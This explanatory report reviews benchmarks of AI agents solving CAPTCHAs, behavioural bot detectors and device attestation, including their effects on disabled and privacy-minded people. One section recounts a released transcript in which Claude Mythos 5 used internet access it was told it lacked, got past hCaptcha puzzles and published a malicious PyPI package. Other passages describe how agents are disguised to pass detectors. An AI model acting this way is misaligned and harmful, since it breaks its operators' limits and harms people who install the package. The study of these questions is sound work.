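The best AI agents now solve most of the common kinds of CAPTCHA puzzle when they have plenty of time and a clear view of the page. They do much worse when the puzzle is harder, time is short, or the site also checks how they reached the answer.

The clearest evidence comes from *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Song, Su and colleagues (2026) used it to test eight AI models on ten types of puzzle. Each model saw a web page, clicked, dragged or typed, then saw the result, and repeated this until it submitted an answer or ran out of tries, steps or time. The puzzles ran in a simulator, not on live websites. The paper came out in June 2026, so the models date from that spring or earlier.

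| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Hard variants | Valid action record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20% | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| GLM-5V | 16% | 16% | 4% | 1% |
| Qwen-Max | 9% | 9% | 0% | 3% |

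A clean page shows only the puzzle, and only the final answer counts. A cluttered page surrounds the puzzle with ordinary website content and sometimes decoy buttons. On cluttered pages, some agents worked on the wrong part of the page or kept rereading it without starting the puzzle.

The hard variants cover only five of the ten types, so Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 90% to 62% understates the effect of difficulty. It averaged 98% on the normal versions of those five. GPT-5.4 fell from 79% to 37%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74% to 24%.

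Harder puzzles stopped more agents, but Song and colleagues report no results for people, so we don't know how many people those puzzles would stop. The changes don't look promising for people with disabilities. The hard sliders have smaller handles and need more exact placement, which is difficult for someone with a tremor. The hard jigsaws put the gap in a low-contrast part of the picture, which is difficult for someone with low vision.

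Without a human baseline, we also can't tell whether 90% on clean pages is better than people would do. In the large studies of people, accuracy on picture puzzles ranged from 71% to 93%, but those studies used different puzzles. Even an agent that does worse than the average person will do better than someone who can't see the pictures.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. Song and colleagues don't say how many puzzles each percentage is based on, and some results are odd. GPT-5.4 solved 69% of sliders on clean pages but 100% on cluttered ones, and it's hard to see how clutter could make a slider easier.

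### Which puzzles still stop agents

The averages also hide large differences between types of puzzle. These are the results on clean pages:

| Puzzle | Average of the eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Typing distorted text | 85% | 100% |
| Dragging a jigsaw piece into place | 56% | 98% |
| Moving a slider to close a gap | 54% | 98% |
| Arithmetic and logic | 53% | 96% |
| Picking pictures that match a category | 47% | 98% |
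| Choosing the missing part of a picture | 44% | 98% |
| Clicking objects in a picture in order | 43% | 97% |
| Moving pieces to make five in a row | 38% | 88% |
| Putting swapped tiles back | 25% | 97% |
| Clicking symbols in order | 21% | 56% |

Distorted text is now a weak test. Four of the eight models got all of it right, and a fifth got 98%. But no model did well at clicking symbols in order.

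On the puzzles in between, the results depend on the model. GPT-5.4 scored 98% on picking pictures by category but only 37% on swapped tiles, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the five-in-a-row puzzle, scoring 88% compared with 63% for Claude Opus 4.6. A designer who chooses a puzzle because one leading model fails it may find that another passes it easily.

Stronger and weaker models also made different mistakes. The weaker ones misread letters or pictures. Mid-range models often identified the right object but clicked slightly to one side of it. The strongest mostly failed on puzzles with several steps, where they had to click things in order or keep track of a changing layout. Agents also got stuck repeating attempts that had already failed.

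### When the actions have to support the answer

In the last column of the first table, a correct answer counts only if the record of the agent's clicks and movements supports it. For a slider, the record must show that the agent dragged it. For swapped tiles, each move must be one the puzzle allows. This is a simple behavioural signal, which is evidence from how a task is done rather than whether the answer is right.

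Eight of the ten puzzle types have this check. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 88% on those eight when only the answer counted and 24% with the check. GPT-5.4 fell from 66% to 26%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 71% to 45%, the highest average with the check.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved fewer puzzles when the record counted as well as the answer, but the size of the drop varied widely by puzzle type. Its score fell from 97% to 0% on tile puzzles, from 98% to 10% on sliders, and from 63% to 60% on five in a row. The drop on tile puzzles looks more like a consistent habit in how the model operates the page than a failure to understand the puzzle. A developer might be able to change that habit without making the model more capable, so these low scores may not last.

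The scores also don't show how agents would do on a live site. Song and colleagues say that HLL doesn't reproduce the full bot detection that real services use, which could make a live site harder for agents. No people took the test, so its false rejection rate is unknown. Most people would presumably pass because they drag the slider, but someone who moves it with a keyboard might leave no drag to record.

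### What has changed since 2025

A year earlier, even the best agents failed most puzzles. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) built 225 puzzles of 20 types. People solved 93.3% of them, while the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model, solved 40%. Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came next, with 25% each. The o3 agent cost about four times as much to run as the GPT-4.1 agent.

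Luo and colleagues chose puzzles they expected to be easy for people and hard for agents. They left out distorted text and simple picture recognition because basic programs could already solve them. Each agent saw each type of puzzle only once, so the 40% probably means o3 solved 8 of 20.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, also from 2025, reports a test of three AI models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2 picture puzzles, using Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. The test had only 75 trials across the three models, so the gap between the first two is a single trial. Roundtable is building its own system for proving that a user is human, so it has a commercial interest in how well CAPTCHAs work.

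The agents could try up to five puzzles in each trial, and often tried more, so their success rate on any one puzzle was lower:

| Type of grid | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures stay the same | 47% | 56% | 23% |
| New pictures replace those clicked | 21% | 13% | 2% |
| One object can cover several squares | 0% | 2% | 1% |

The agents often mistook the new pictures for an error and tried to undo what they had done. When an object covered several squares, they struggled to find its edges. Roundtable's researchers had the impression that this last type was the easiest of the three for people. The students at Irvine got 93% of reCAPTCHA v2's pictures right on the easy setting.

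The best score on a broad set of puzzles therefore rose from 40% in May 2025 to 90% in June 2026. The two benchmarks used different sets of puzzles and different rules, so the scores don't show exactly how much progress there was, but agents have very probably improved a lot. Both benchmarks include sliders, jigsaws and clicking things in order. The distorted text in HLL doesn't explain the higher score, since Claude Opus 4.6 still averages 89% without it.

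The older work makes it harder to tell why agents failed. Song and colleagues say that earlier tests, including the benchmarks Open CaptchaWorld and MCA-Bench, mostly counted correct answers or successful attacks. An agent that didn't recognise a traffic light and one that recognised it but clicked in the wrong place would both score zero.

HLL didn't include the models released since the summer, but a game provides some evidence about them. OpenAI's GPT-6 has completed all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", according to 爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. The game, by the developer Neal Agarwal, starts with something like an ordinary CAPTCHA and becomes increasingly absurd. Players have to find Waldo in a crowd, draw a perfect circle and park a car.

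Many people get stuck on the game. One of Schneier's readers, who had worked for years in biology, couldn't get past a level where players must select the squares containing a vegetable. GPT-6's success shows that a long series of unfamiliar puzzles is no longer enough to stop a leading model, but because the game isn't a security control, we can't tell from this result how often the model would get past a real site's defences.

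### The model that got stuck

The transcript that Anthropic released in September 2026 seems to suggest the opposite. In it, Claude Mythos 5, a model capable of breaking into computer systems, struggles with CAPTCHAs for hundreds of pages.

The model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given it access. It decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, which required an account. It settled on this plan within its first 70 actions but didn't publish the package until around action 1,400. Anthropic says the model spent most of the session trying to upload the package, although this includes time looking for an email address and a phone number to register with.

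The transcript is 1,022 pages long, according to *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026). A TechCrunch report, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026) quotes, describes the model working on CAPTCHAs from page 45 to page 140, from page 480 to page 505, and then for about another 150 pages. Together, these stretches make up roughly a quarter of the transcript.

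According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model had no trouble with distorted text but was slowed by picture puzzles from hCaptcha, a large CAPTCHA company, in which it had to pick the odd animal out. It spent a long time comparing two nearly identical crocodiles. Even after it learned to solve the puzzles, the site kept rejecting it because its reasoning took more than two minutes and the test expired.

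The letters were the easy part for the model, as they were for the leading models in HLL, but some of the press coverage missed this. Dellinger (2026), in *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*, took the episode as proof that "those squiggly letters are hard for machines to read". Dellinger's other conclusion, that the model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA "efficiently", is much closer to what happened.

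The CAPTCHA delayed Claude Mythos 5 for a long time but eventually accepted it as human. The model then published the package, and 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI took it down within the hour. A delay is useful if it gives someone time to notice the attack, but Anthropic found out only later, when it searched old transcripts.

### Why both results can be true

Schneier compared the transcript with the reports about GPT-6 and the game, and concluded, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." But the results conflict less than they seem to, because the conditions were so different.

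Time limits explain much of the difference in results. HLL gave agents up to 20 minutes per puzzle. People in the earlier studies usually finished a picture puzzle in about half a minute or less, and the tests that Claude Mythos 5 faced expired while it was still working on them. An agent that takes three minutes to find the right answer would pass in HLL but fail on a site with a two-minute limit.

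A site could therefore stop some agents today by setting a shorter time limit. But that would also shut out people who need more time, and a faster model could finish within the limit without being any better at the puzzles.

Another difference is how well the agent could see and operate the page. HLL showed each model the page and gave it a working way to click and drag. Claude Mythos 5 had trouble seeing the pictures and clicking on its choices, and once failed to detect that the CAPTCHA had opened in a new window. These failures have little to do with whether a model can tell two crocodiles apart, and better software for operating a browser could remove them without any change to the model.

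The puzzles also differed. HLL has no odd-one-out puzzle like hCaptcha's, and models that do well on one type of puzzle can do badly on another.

More reasoning doesn't always help. In Roundtable's test, GPT-5 did worst largely because it spent so long reasoning that the puzzles timed out, and it kept clicking and unclicking the same square. Luo and colleagues asked people and models to count the steps needed to click a few icons in order. A person counted three, while o3 counted five because it treated things like remembering the order as separate steps. More recently, *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a strong model that lost 20 points because it rejected the correct answer supplied by a simple program, while weaker models accepted it.

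This contradicts the expectation that a more capable model will be better at everything. Designers also can't count on overthinking to remain a weakness. Developers have good reason to make these models faster and more decisive, if only because customers don't like waiting.

Finally, the transcript covers only one session with one model, so it shows that a very capable model can get badly stuck, but not how often. HLL's percentages are better evidence of how often agents succeed, though the transcript is more useful for seeing what can go wrong on a real site.

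### The case for keeping the puzzles

CAPTCHA companies argue that results like these don't make their products useless. hCaptcha (2026) published a defence on its website in February, before either HLL or the transcript appeared. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but two of its arguments deserve an answer.

A CAPTCHA can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack, because it can reduce the number of attacks by making them slower and more expensive. hCaptcha says it regularly sees total attack volume fall by 70–90% on sites that start using its Enterprise product, even if they already had other protection.

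That would be a large benefit, but the figure doesn't show that agents fail the puzzles. Enterprise also includes invisible checks, and hCaptcha says most visitors to sites using them never see a puzzle. The drop could come mostly from those checks, or from attackers moving on to easier sites. hCaptcha doesn't say how many sites the figure covers. It also gives no false rejection rate, so a site owner can't tell how many people the product turned away along with the attackers.

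The transcript partly supports the argument about cost. Claude Mythos 5 had to do a lot of work to get past the CAPTCHAs, and an attacker who had to pay for that much computing for every account might well give up. But the cost falls if the model improves with practice, or if it needs only one account, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

hCaptcha's other argument is that its puzzles keep changing. If programs start to solve one type more often, the company changes or drops it. It expects AI models to go on seeing things differently from people in ways that will be hard to remove, including in tasks that take a person only a few seconds. If that's right, a benchmark made up of fixed puzzles will underestimate a CAPTCHA that its designers update every few weeks.

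The results for clicking symbols in order suggest that the gaps between models and people are real, but it is unclear how long each will last. *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (Schneier, 2026) reports on a September 2026 study of a solver that improves with use. The solver got 85.4% of answers right across 16 classes of picture. The researchers then simulated a year in which the CAPTCHA's operator changed its pictures every month to defeat the solver, and the solver recovered every time.

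The simulated operator changed only its pictures, whereas hCaptcha says it also replaces whole types of puzzle, which may be harder to keep up with. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a program that fails a puzzle this month will also fail it next month.

Constant change also causes problems for people. Nobody has practised a new puzzle, and a designer hurrying to replace a broken one has less time to find out whether older or disabled people can solve the replacement. hCaptcha says that its puzzles stay easy for people, but its post includes no human pass rates.

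## Does the way a task is done still give agents away?

An agent that gets the right answer may still click, type and choose differently from a person. In the HLL tests, for example, even the best models' scores fell sharply once the record of their actions had to support the answer. Behavioural signals might therefore separate agents from people without making anyone do a harder task. They usually do in experiments, although most of the agents tested were not trying to behave like people.

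### What an invisible check observes

Invisible bot detection combines evidence about the visitor's device, network and behaviour. Device evidence includes the browser version, screen size, installed fonts and any sign that software is controlling the browser. Network evidence includes the visitor's internet address and its reputation. Behavioural evidence covers pointer movements, scrolling, typing rhythm and the order of the visitor's actions.

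Many sites check for agents without blocking them. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) studied the home pages of 10,000 popular sites. Of the sites they managed to scan, 46% checked for at least one signal whose only use is to detect automation. But when the researchers visited with undisguised automated browsers, only 7% to 15% of sites blocked them, depending on the browser's set-up. Sites may guard their login and payment pages more closely.

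Cloudflare's Precursor, for example, turns observations of a visitor's behaviour into a score. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) says the rollout to all customers began on 13 July 2026. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that Cloudflare adds a script to the pages it delivers for a site. The script records pointer movements, keyboard activity and whether the page is in view, and sends this record to Cloudflare at regular intervals. Programs then check the record for different patterns, such as typing when no text box is selected, and Cloudflare weighs the results together to adjust the visitor's bot score. The record builds up over the whole visit, whereas a CAPTCHA tests the visitor at a single moment.

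The site then compares the score with a threshold. Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Gates* that reCAPTCHA v3 scores each visit from 0 to 1, with a default threshold of 0.5. They searched about 350,000 home pages for four major detection services and found at least one on 35,786. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these, so most of these sites scored visitors without a puzzle. As with a puzzle's pass mark, a stricter threshold stops more agents but refuses more people.

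### Equal results, different behaviour

Psychologists have spent decades designing short tasks that show how people think, and researchers can use these to test whether behaviour reveals anything that results don't. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, May 2026) used a picture CAPTCHA and 29 other tasks, mostly from psychology, each taking less than a minute. It compared 97 people, recruited through a website for paid research participants, with 150 agent runs, 50 each by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

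One task is to repeat a string of digits in order. The result is the share the participant gets right, and the behavioural signals include whether they remember the first and last digits better than the middle ones. Another task is to draw cards from four decks that carry different risks. One of its signals is how often a player stays with a deck that has just paid out.

The researchers call their approach a "Process Turing Test", because it compares how people and machines arrive at their answers, not the answers themselves.

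On 13 of the 30 tasks, the results of people and agents showed no statistically significant difference. The typical gap on those tasks was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 1.29 on the other 17. The researchers then trained one detector on the results and another on the behavioural signals, and measured the average AUC of each:

| Evidence | 13 tasks with equal results | Other 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
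| Results alone | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Behavioural signals | 0.88 | 0.87 |

On the 13 tasks, using results to distinguish agents from people was barely better than guessing, but behaviour ranked a random agent as more agent-like than a random person 88% of the time (an AUC of 0.88). Behaviour worked about equally well whether or not the agents matched people's results. An AUC of 0.88 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.51 between people's behaviour and agents', while an AUC of 0.55 requires only about 0.05.

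An AUC of 0.88 is still too low for a site to refuse visitors on the basis of one short task. If the detector's scores for people and agents follow bell curves of the same width, a site that refuses 1% of people will catch only about a quarter of agents. To catch half of them, it must refuse about 5% of people. More tasks should help, but they also require more effort from visitors. Rmus and colleagues' detector combining three of the tasks had an AUC of 0.89, although it also had to recognise five other AI models.

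The main detector was tested on the same three models it had learned from, so its score doesn't show how well it would detect an unfamiliar one. All three models date from 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones. Agents did worse than people on some tasks, many of which involved moving pictures that the agents saw only as still screenshots. The researchers expect those gaps to shrink, so agents will probably match people on more tasks.

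Three of the four authors, including Rmus, work for Proof of Human, which sells a behaviour-based detector, so they have a commercial interest in finding that this kind of detection works.

### When models learn from people

Rmus and colleagues also tested models that had learned from records of human behaviour. One was Centaur, which other researchers had trained on more than 10 million human choices from over 160 psychology experiments. Centaur works only with text, so this part of the study used three decision-making tasks that could be written out in words.

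A new detector classified 8% of GPT-5's runs as human, 44% of Centaur's, and none of Claude Sonnet 4.5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The researchers then trained other models directly on the three tasks, with two degrees of targeting. The table gives the average share of these models' runs that the detector classified as human.

| Training | Same task, same signals | Same task, new signals | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
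| Less targeted | 42% | 34% | 17% |
| Most targeted | 66% | 39% | 20% |

The most targeted training made the models look much more human on the task they had practised, but very little of what they learned about imitating people carried over to a new task. On the practised task, the best model passed as human in 90.5% of its runs, and the most targeted training led the less targeted training by 24 percentage points. On a new task, that lead shrank to 3 points.

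Agrawal, one of the paper's authors and a co-founder of the company, concludes in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* that the test is robust as long as the AI doesn't know how the detector will evaluate it. A website can't easily meet this condition because every visitor can see the task. The site can keep its choice of signals secret, but new signals gave less protection than new tasks, and when only the signals changed, the detector still classified 39% of the runs as human.

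The paper therefore suggests generating new tasks automatically. But a detector can't recognise normal human behaviour on a new task until enough people, including older and disabled people, have done it. A site that changes its tasks every week would have to keep collecting this data. If the detector is kept secret, outsiders also can't easily check which people it refuses.

Agrawal also argues, more hopefully, that models are becoming more capable without becoming more like people. On average across the three tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all behaved less like people than a very small open model did. If that pattern holds, stronger agents won't automatically be harder to detect, and behavioural checks will avoid the main weakness of puzzles. But the study tested only four models at one point in time, and their order changed from task to task. GPT-5 was the most humanlike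 of the four on one task and the least on another.

### Behaviour on ordinary web pages

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) looked at more ordinary behaviour than gambling with cards, which most websites won't ask their customers to do. The researchers, from the University of California, Davis, had 56 students and seven AI agents book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study. The agents included ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. For each visit, a detector classified the visitor as a person or as a particular agent.

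The detector had an F1 score of 0.82 using device evidence alone, 0.999 using behaviour alone, and 1.000 using both. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and equals 1 when there are none. People moved the pointer continuously across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. People also typed more slowly and much less evenly than the agents.

Using behaviour alone, the detector was far less reliable on a task it hadn't seen during training. Its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task, but adding the device evidence raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the drop may come from mistaking one agent for another, which doesn't harm people. The device evidence may also look better here than it would on a real site, because the students used their own computers and the agents ran on different ones. Wang and colleagues acknowledge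 that people and agents could easily share the same kind of browser and computer in practice.

Much of what gives agents away seems to come from the software that operates the browser rather than from the AI model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to reveal themselves by pausing to reason between bursts of activity. Their detector recognised all 1,025 sessions by an agent that used Claude, but it didn't need the pauses because it could rely on traces that automation software leaves in the record of clicks and movements. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, whereas the agent did other tasks, such as filling in forms, so the detector could have been telling the tasks apart. But it did just as well without the signals most closely tied to the task.

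The same study suggests why older detectors miss agents. When the researchers trained four detectors to tell people from traditional bots, three mistook between 30% and 39% of agent sessions for people. The mistake disappeared when they added agents as a third category. So a site may be able to improve its detection a good deal just by updating the examples its detector learns from.

However, a signal that comes from the software can disappear when a developer changes the software, even if the model stays the same. Wang and colleagues note that current agents don't try to hide by default, and they expect an arms race if that changes. The arms race may have already begun. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports that the detector from Davis classified an agent built to mimic people as human in all 30 of its sessions. A detector's near-perfect score against agents that aren't hiding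 is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will detect agents that are.

### How the commercial detectors compare

The products available to websites do worse than the detectors in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, only one of their seven agents, Manus, failed to complete the tasks. Manus identifies itself to Cloudflare, so the controls probably didn't have to detect it. The test predates Precursor and didn't cover Cloudflare's paid products.

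Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* (undated) compares five invisible detectors. Traditional bots, browser automation tools and AI agents carried out tasks such as signing up for an account and writing a product review. Detection rates ranged from 33% to 87%, with 150 sessions per detector. Roundtable's own product, Proof of Human, caught the most sessions, followed by reCAPTCHA v3 and hCaptcha. FingerprintJS Pro and Cloudflare's Turnstile, which relied mainly on the device and the network, caught the fewest.

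A newer edition of the comparison, from October 2026, ran each agent 20 times. Turnstile detected none of the three AI agents. reCAPTCHA v3 detected 72% to 100% of their runs, but none of the runs by one disguised scripted bot.

The two editions don't show whether detection is improving. The earlier one combines AI agents and simpler bots in a single percentage, so its figures can't be compared with the newer ones. It mentions that ChatGPT's agent got past reCAPTCHA v3. That detector seems to have done better against AI agents in October, but the agents and the detectors may both have changed in between. The samples are also small. Even if a detector misses all 20 runs, its true detection rate could be as high as about 14%.

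A larger problem with the earlier edition is that no people took part, so a detector that flagged every visitor would have scored 100%. Roundtable acknowledges that a full evaluation would also measure how often each system flags people by mistake. The earlier edition also counted hCaptcha as detecting an agent whenever it showed a challenge that the agent didn't solve. Many agents didn't try, so this inflated hCaptcha's score. Roundtable was also ranking its own product against its competitors'. Hardy and Agrawal, who wrote up the earlier edition, co-founded Roundtable and also co-wrote the psychology study, so the two pieces of research aren't independent.

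The disguised bot, a script much less capable than an AI agent, got past a detector that caught most of the agents' runs. Invisible detection checks for resemblance to people, so a simple program with a good disguise can do better than a more capable one without a disguise. Such a detector will therefore tend to stop programs that aren't disguised, including shopping assistants working for paying customers.

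Some visits also involve both a person and an agent. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* covers a day a few weeks after the launch when Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 zones (a zone is roughly a website). They found that control often passed from a person to an agent and back during a single visit. For example, a customer might browse a shop and then let an assistant handle the checkout. Even if a detector correctly spotted the handover, the shop would not know whether the customer had agreed to it unless the assistant identified itself, for instance by signing its requests.

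### Which people look like agents

Elmore and Wolters say a pointer's movements look human because the wrist moves in an arc, the hand trembles slightly, and people overshoot and correct themselves. That describes someone using a mouse. A blind person with a screen reader may do everything from the keyboard, and someone who can move very little may use a switch, a device with one or two buttons for stepping through the choices on a page. Neither produces the movements that the detector associates with people, and neither did the agents in the Davis study.

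That makes false rejection plausible, but the evidence on how often it happens is thin and contradictory. Friendly Captcha, which sells a rival product, claims in *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* that reCAPTCHA v3 treats the use of screen readers, switches, eye-tracking software and voice control as unusual, so people who use them are more likely to get a picture puzzle. The Bureau of Internet Accessibility's *How To Make CAPTCHA Accessible To Everyone* claims the opposite, that screen reader users are "extremely unlikely" to see a traditional CAPTCHA after an invisible check. It seems to be describing the older tick-box version, so both claims could be true. But W3C found that even the tick-box version sometimes treated blind visitors as possible bots.

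The overall error rates that companies report can hide much higher rates in small groups. The security firm DataDome says that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge, according to AIMultiple's *Bot detection software*. That rate would be low, but if all the errors fell on a group that made up 0.5% of visitors, up to one in 50 of its members would see a challenge.

In an older post about Turnstile, Cloudflare said that it had blocked over a million automated attempts to sign up for its own service in a month "without a reported false positive". To report one, a person whom the page refused would have had to work out what had happened and then complain to a company with which they had no account. WebAIM's survey found that screen reader users seldom do that.

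The experiments also don't show whether the detectors work as well for someone who uses a switch. The participants in the Davis study were all undergraduates, and those in the psychology study came from a single online pool. Both groups of researchers list this as a limitation.

The announcement of Precursor doesn't mention assistive technology or give a false rejection rate. A site's owner can first run it in "monitor" mode, in which its signals don't affect anyone's score. In "armed" mode, visitors who have already passed a check can lose their clearance and face another one during the same visit, perhaps halfway through a long form. Cloudflare's technical documentation, *Precursor*, warns that some sites may see more traffic with a bot score below 30 when they arm it. This could mean that Precursor is finding more bots or mistaking more people for them, and the owner can't tell which from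 the score.

People who use privacy tools can also look suspicious, because the tools hide or alter some of the evidence that detectors rely on. The effect depends on the tool. The home page of *Cap* (tiagozip, 2026), an open-source CAPTCHA, gives examples of how it treats different browsers. Brave and LibreWolf, two browsers designed for privacy, pass within about two seconds, but a browser with an extension that stops sites from identifying it by the way it draws images gets a harder puzzle. These are the developer's own examples, so they show that the problem exists but not how many people it affects.

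People may also look suspicious because they have little history. Ousat and colleagues found that detectors' verdicts on AI agents depended more on the browser and account the agents presented than on how humanlike their behaviour was. If detectors judge people the same way, someone who has just bought a laptop, or stays logged out and clears their browsing data every day, could get a poor score however naturally they move the mouse.

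Better training data should help, as it did for detectors of AI-written essays. A company could pay people who use screen readers, switches or voice control to visit ordinary websites, then train its detector on recordings of those visits. It could also publish the error rate for each group. A detector that identifies which visitors use assistive technology and makes allowances for them would be harder to justify, because it would be inferring that people have a disability from how they browse.

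### What continuous observation costs

Continuous observation saves visitors the half minute a picture puzzle takes, but they know when they are solving a puzzle, and most won't notice that they are being observed. CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls Precursor a significant expansion of monitoring, because it puts a script on every page of participating sites. Because so many sites use Cloudflare, the company could end up observing how a person moves and types on many unrelated sites.

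Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor collects as little as it can. It records the timing and rhythm of typing but not which keys a person presses. Cloudflare doesn't show the behavioural signals to the site's owner or link them to user accounts, login identities or lasting profiles. These sensible limits rule out the worst possibility, a script that records passwords and private messages.

But rhythm alone can reveal a lot. Wang and colleagues took their typing measures from TypeNet, a system for recognising individuals by how they type. A record detailed enough to pick up the normal tremor of a healthy hand might also pick up the stronger tremor of someone with Parkinson's disease. Cloudflare says it doesn't use the data to identify people, but visitors can't check this because they can't see what happens to the record after it leaves their browser.

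It isn't clear how long a site needs to observe a visitor. In the Davis study, a detector that used both device and behaviour stopped improving after about a minute, and one that used behaviour alone stopped after about three. Watching an entire visit may therefore add little when agents aren't hiding. Lee and Elmore argue for watching longer because suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit, after a one-off check would have finished. It should also be harder for a program to imitate a person for 20 minutes than for 20 seconds. Longer observation could benefit visitors too, since more evidence can, in principle, mean fewer mistakes about people.

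Visitors who object to the script can block it, but they may then have to spend time on challenges. A site that uses Precursor can choose to challenge anyone who arrives without a verified session, either on every page or only on sensitive ones such as the checkout.

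## Can a device or a credential vouch for a person?

A website that can't tell people from agents by their behaviour can instead rely on the visitor's phone, or an organisation that has already checked the visitor, to vouch for them. The visitor then doesn't have to solve anything.

Checking a device or credential avoids one half of the overlap problem. The check requires a digital signature made with a secret key, which an agent without the key can't produce, however capable it is. A blind person with the right phone can pass as easily as anyone else. But an agent may be working for someone who has a key, and many people don't have one.

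### How a device vouches for itself

Device attestation is a cryptographic statement from a device that it is a genuine model running approved software. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, explains that a separate chip or a walled-off part of the main processor signs a description of the device's hardware and software, and a website can check the signature. The owner can't change the description, which is why a website can rely on it and why Doctorow, who writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects to it.

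A site that received such a description from every visitor would learn a lot about them. Privacy Pass, a set of protocols for anonymous tokens, avoids this by splitting the work between organisations. It began as a way to spare users of Tor, an anonymity network, from repeated Cloudflare CAPTCHAs. They could solve one, receive a batch of tokens, and use a token at each later site.

Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe the general version. An "attester" checks something about the visitor, such as whether their device is genuine, and an "issuer" that trusts the attester supplies the token. Apple and Cloudflare launched the best-known example, Private Access Tokens, in 2022. When someone with an iPhone visits a site that uses Cloudflare, the exchange works like this:

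1. Cloudflare, acting for the site, asks the browser for a token.
2. The browser asks Apple, the attester, to vouch for the phone.
3. Apple checks the phone's components and asks Cloudflare, which is also the issuer, for a token.
4. Cloudflare sends the token to the browser, which presents it to the site.
5. Cloudflare checks the token and skips the CAPTCHA.

The issuer signs each single-use token without seeing what is in it, like signing a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. It can later recognise its signature but can't tell which visitor received that token.

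Tatoris and Guerreiro, in *Private Access Tokens*, list what each party learns:

| Party | What it learns | What it doesn't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Website | The visitor's internet address and the page they want | Details of the device |
| Apple | Details of the device | Which site the visitor is on |
| Cloudflare | Which site the visitor is on | Details of the device or how the visitor behaves |

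This privacy depends on the companies keeping their records separate. Mozilla (2026), the maker of the Firefox browser, points out that the attester and the issuer could track people if they combined their records.

Apple checks the phone, but no step in the exchange checks who or what is using it. Tatoris and Guerreiro therefore overstated what the check shows when they announced that visitors could now "prove they're human" without a CAPTCHA. They are more accurate when they tell developers in the same post that a token shows "an authentic device and signed application". The token is still useful because it stops a program on a rented server from pretending to be an iPhone.

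A token isn't tied to its holder, either. Davidson and colleagues warn that many visitors could collect tokens and pass them to one person, who could then exceed a per-person limit. Issuers can make this harder by restricting how many tokens each device gets.

### Google's phone check

Google brought device checks to reCAPTCHA in 2026. When the system flags a visitor as a possible agent, the site can show a QR code that the visitor must scan with a phone. In *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, Zhen (2026) explains that Google intends the code to bring a human into the loop, "prove human presence", and make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile.

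Zhen also reports that Fraud Defense, the wider product, which includes the QR code and invisible scoring, reduced account takeovers by an average of 51%. Zhen gives no separate figure for the QR code or for how many people fail to complete it.

The phone must be one that Google accepts. According to Google's help page, an Android phone needs version 25.41.30 or later of Google Play Services, Google's background software for most Android phones. An iPhone needs iOS 15 or later, and some of the older supported versions also need a reCAPTCHA app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived copy of the page showing that Google already required Play Services in October 2025, six months before it announced the new check.

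The Play Services requirement affects people who have removed Google's software from their phones and use independent versions of Android, such as GrapheneOS and CalyxOS, usually for privacy or security. Doctorow argues that Google's check will make it much easier for companies to block these people. He calls it as bad as Web Environment Integrity, a plan to let websites demand a signed account of a visitor's browser, operating system and device. Google abandoned that plan in 2023 after a public outcry.

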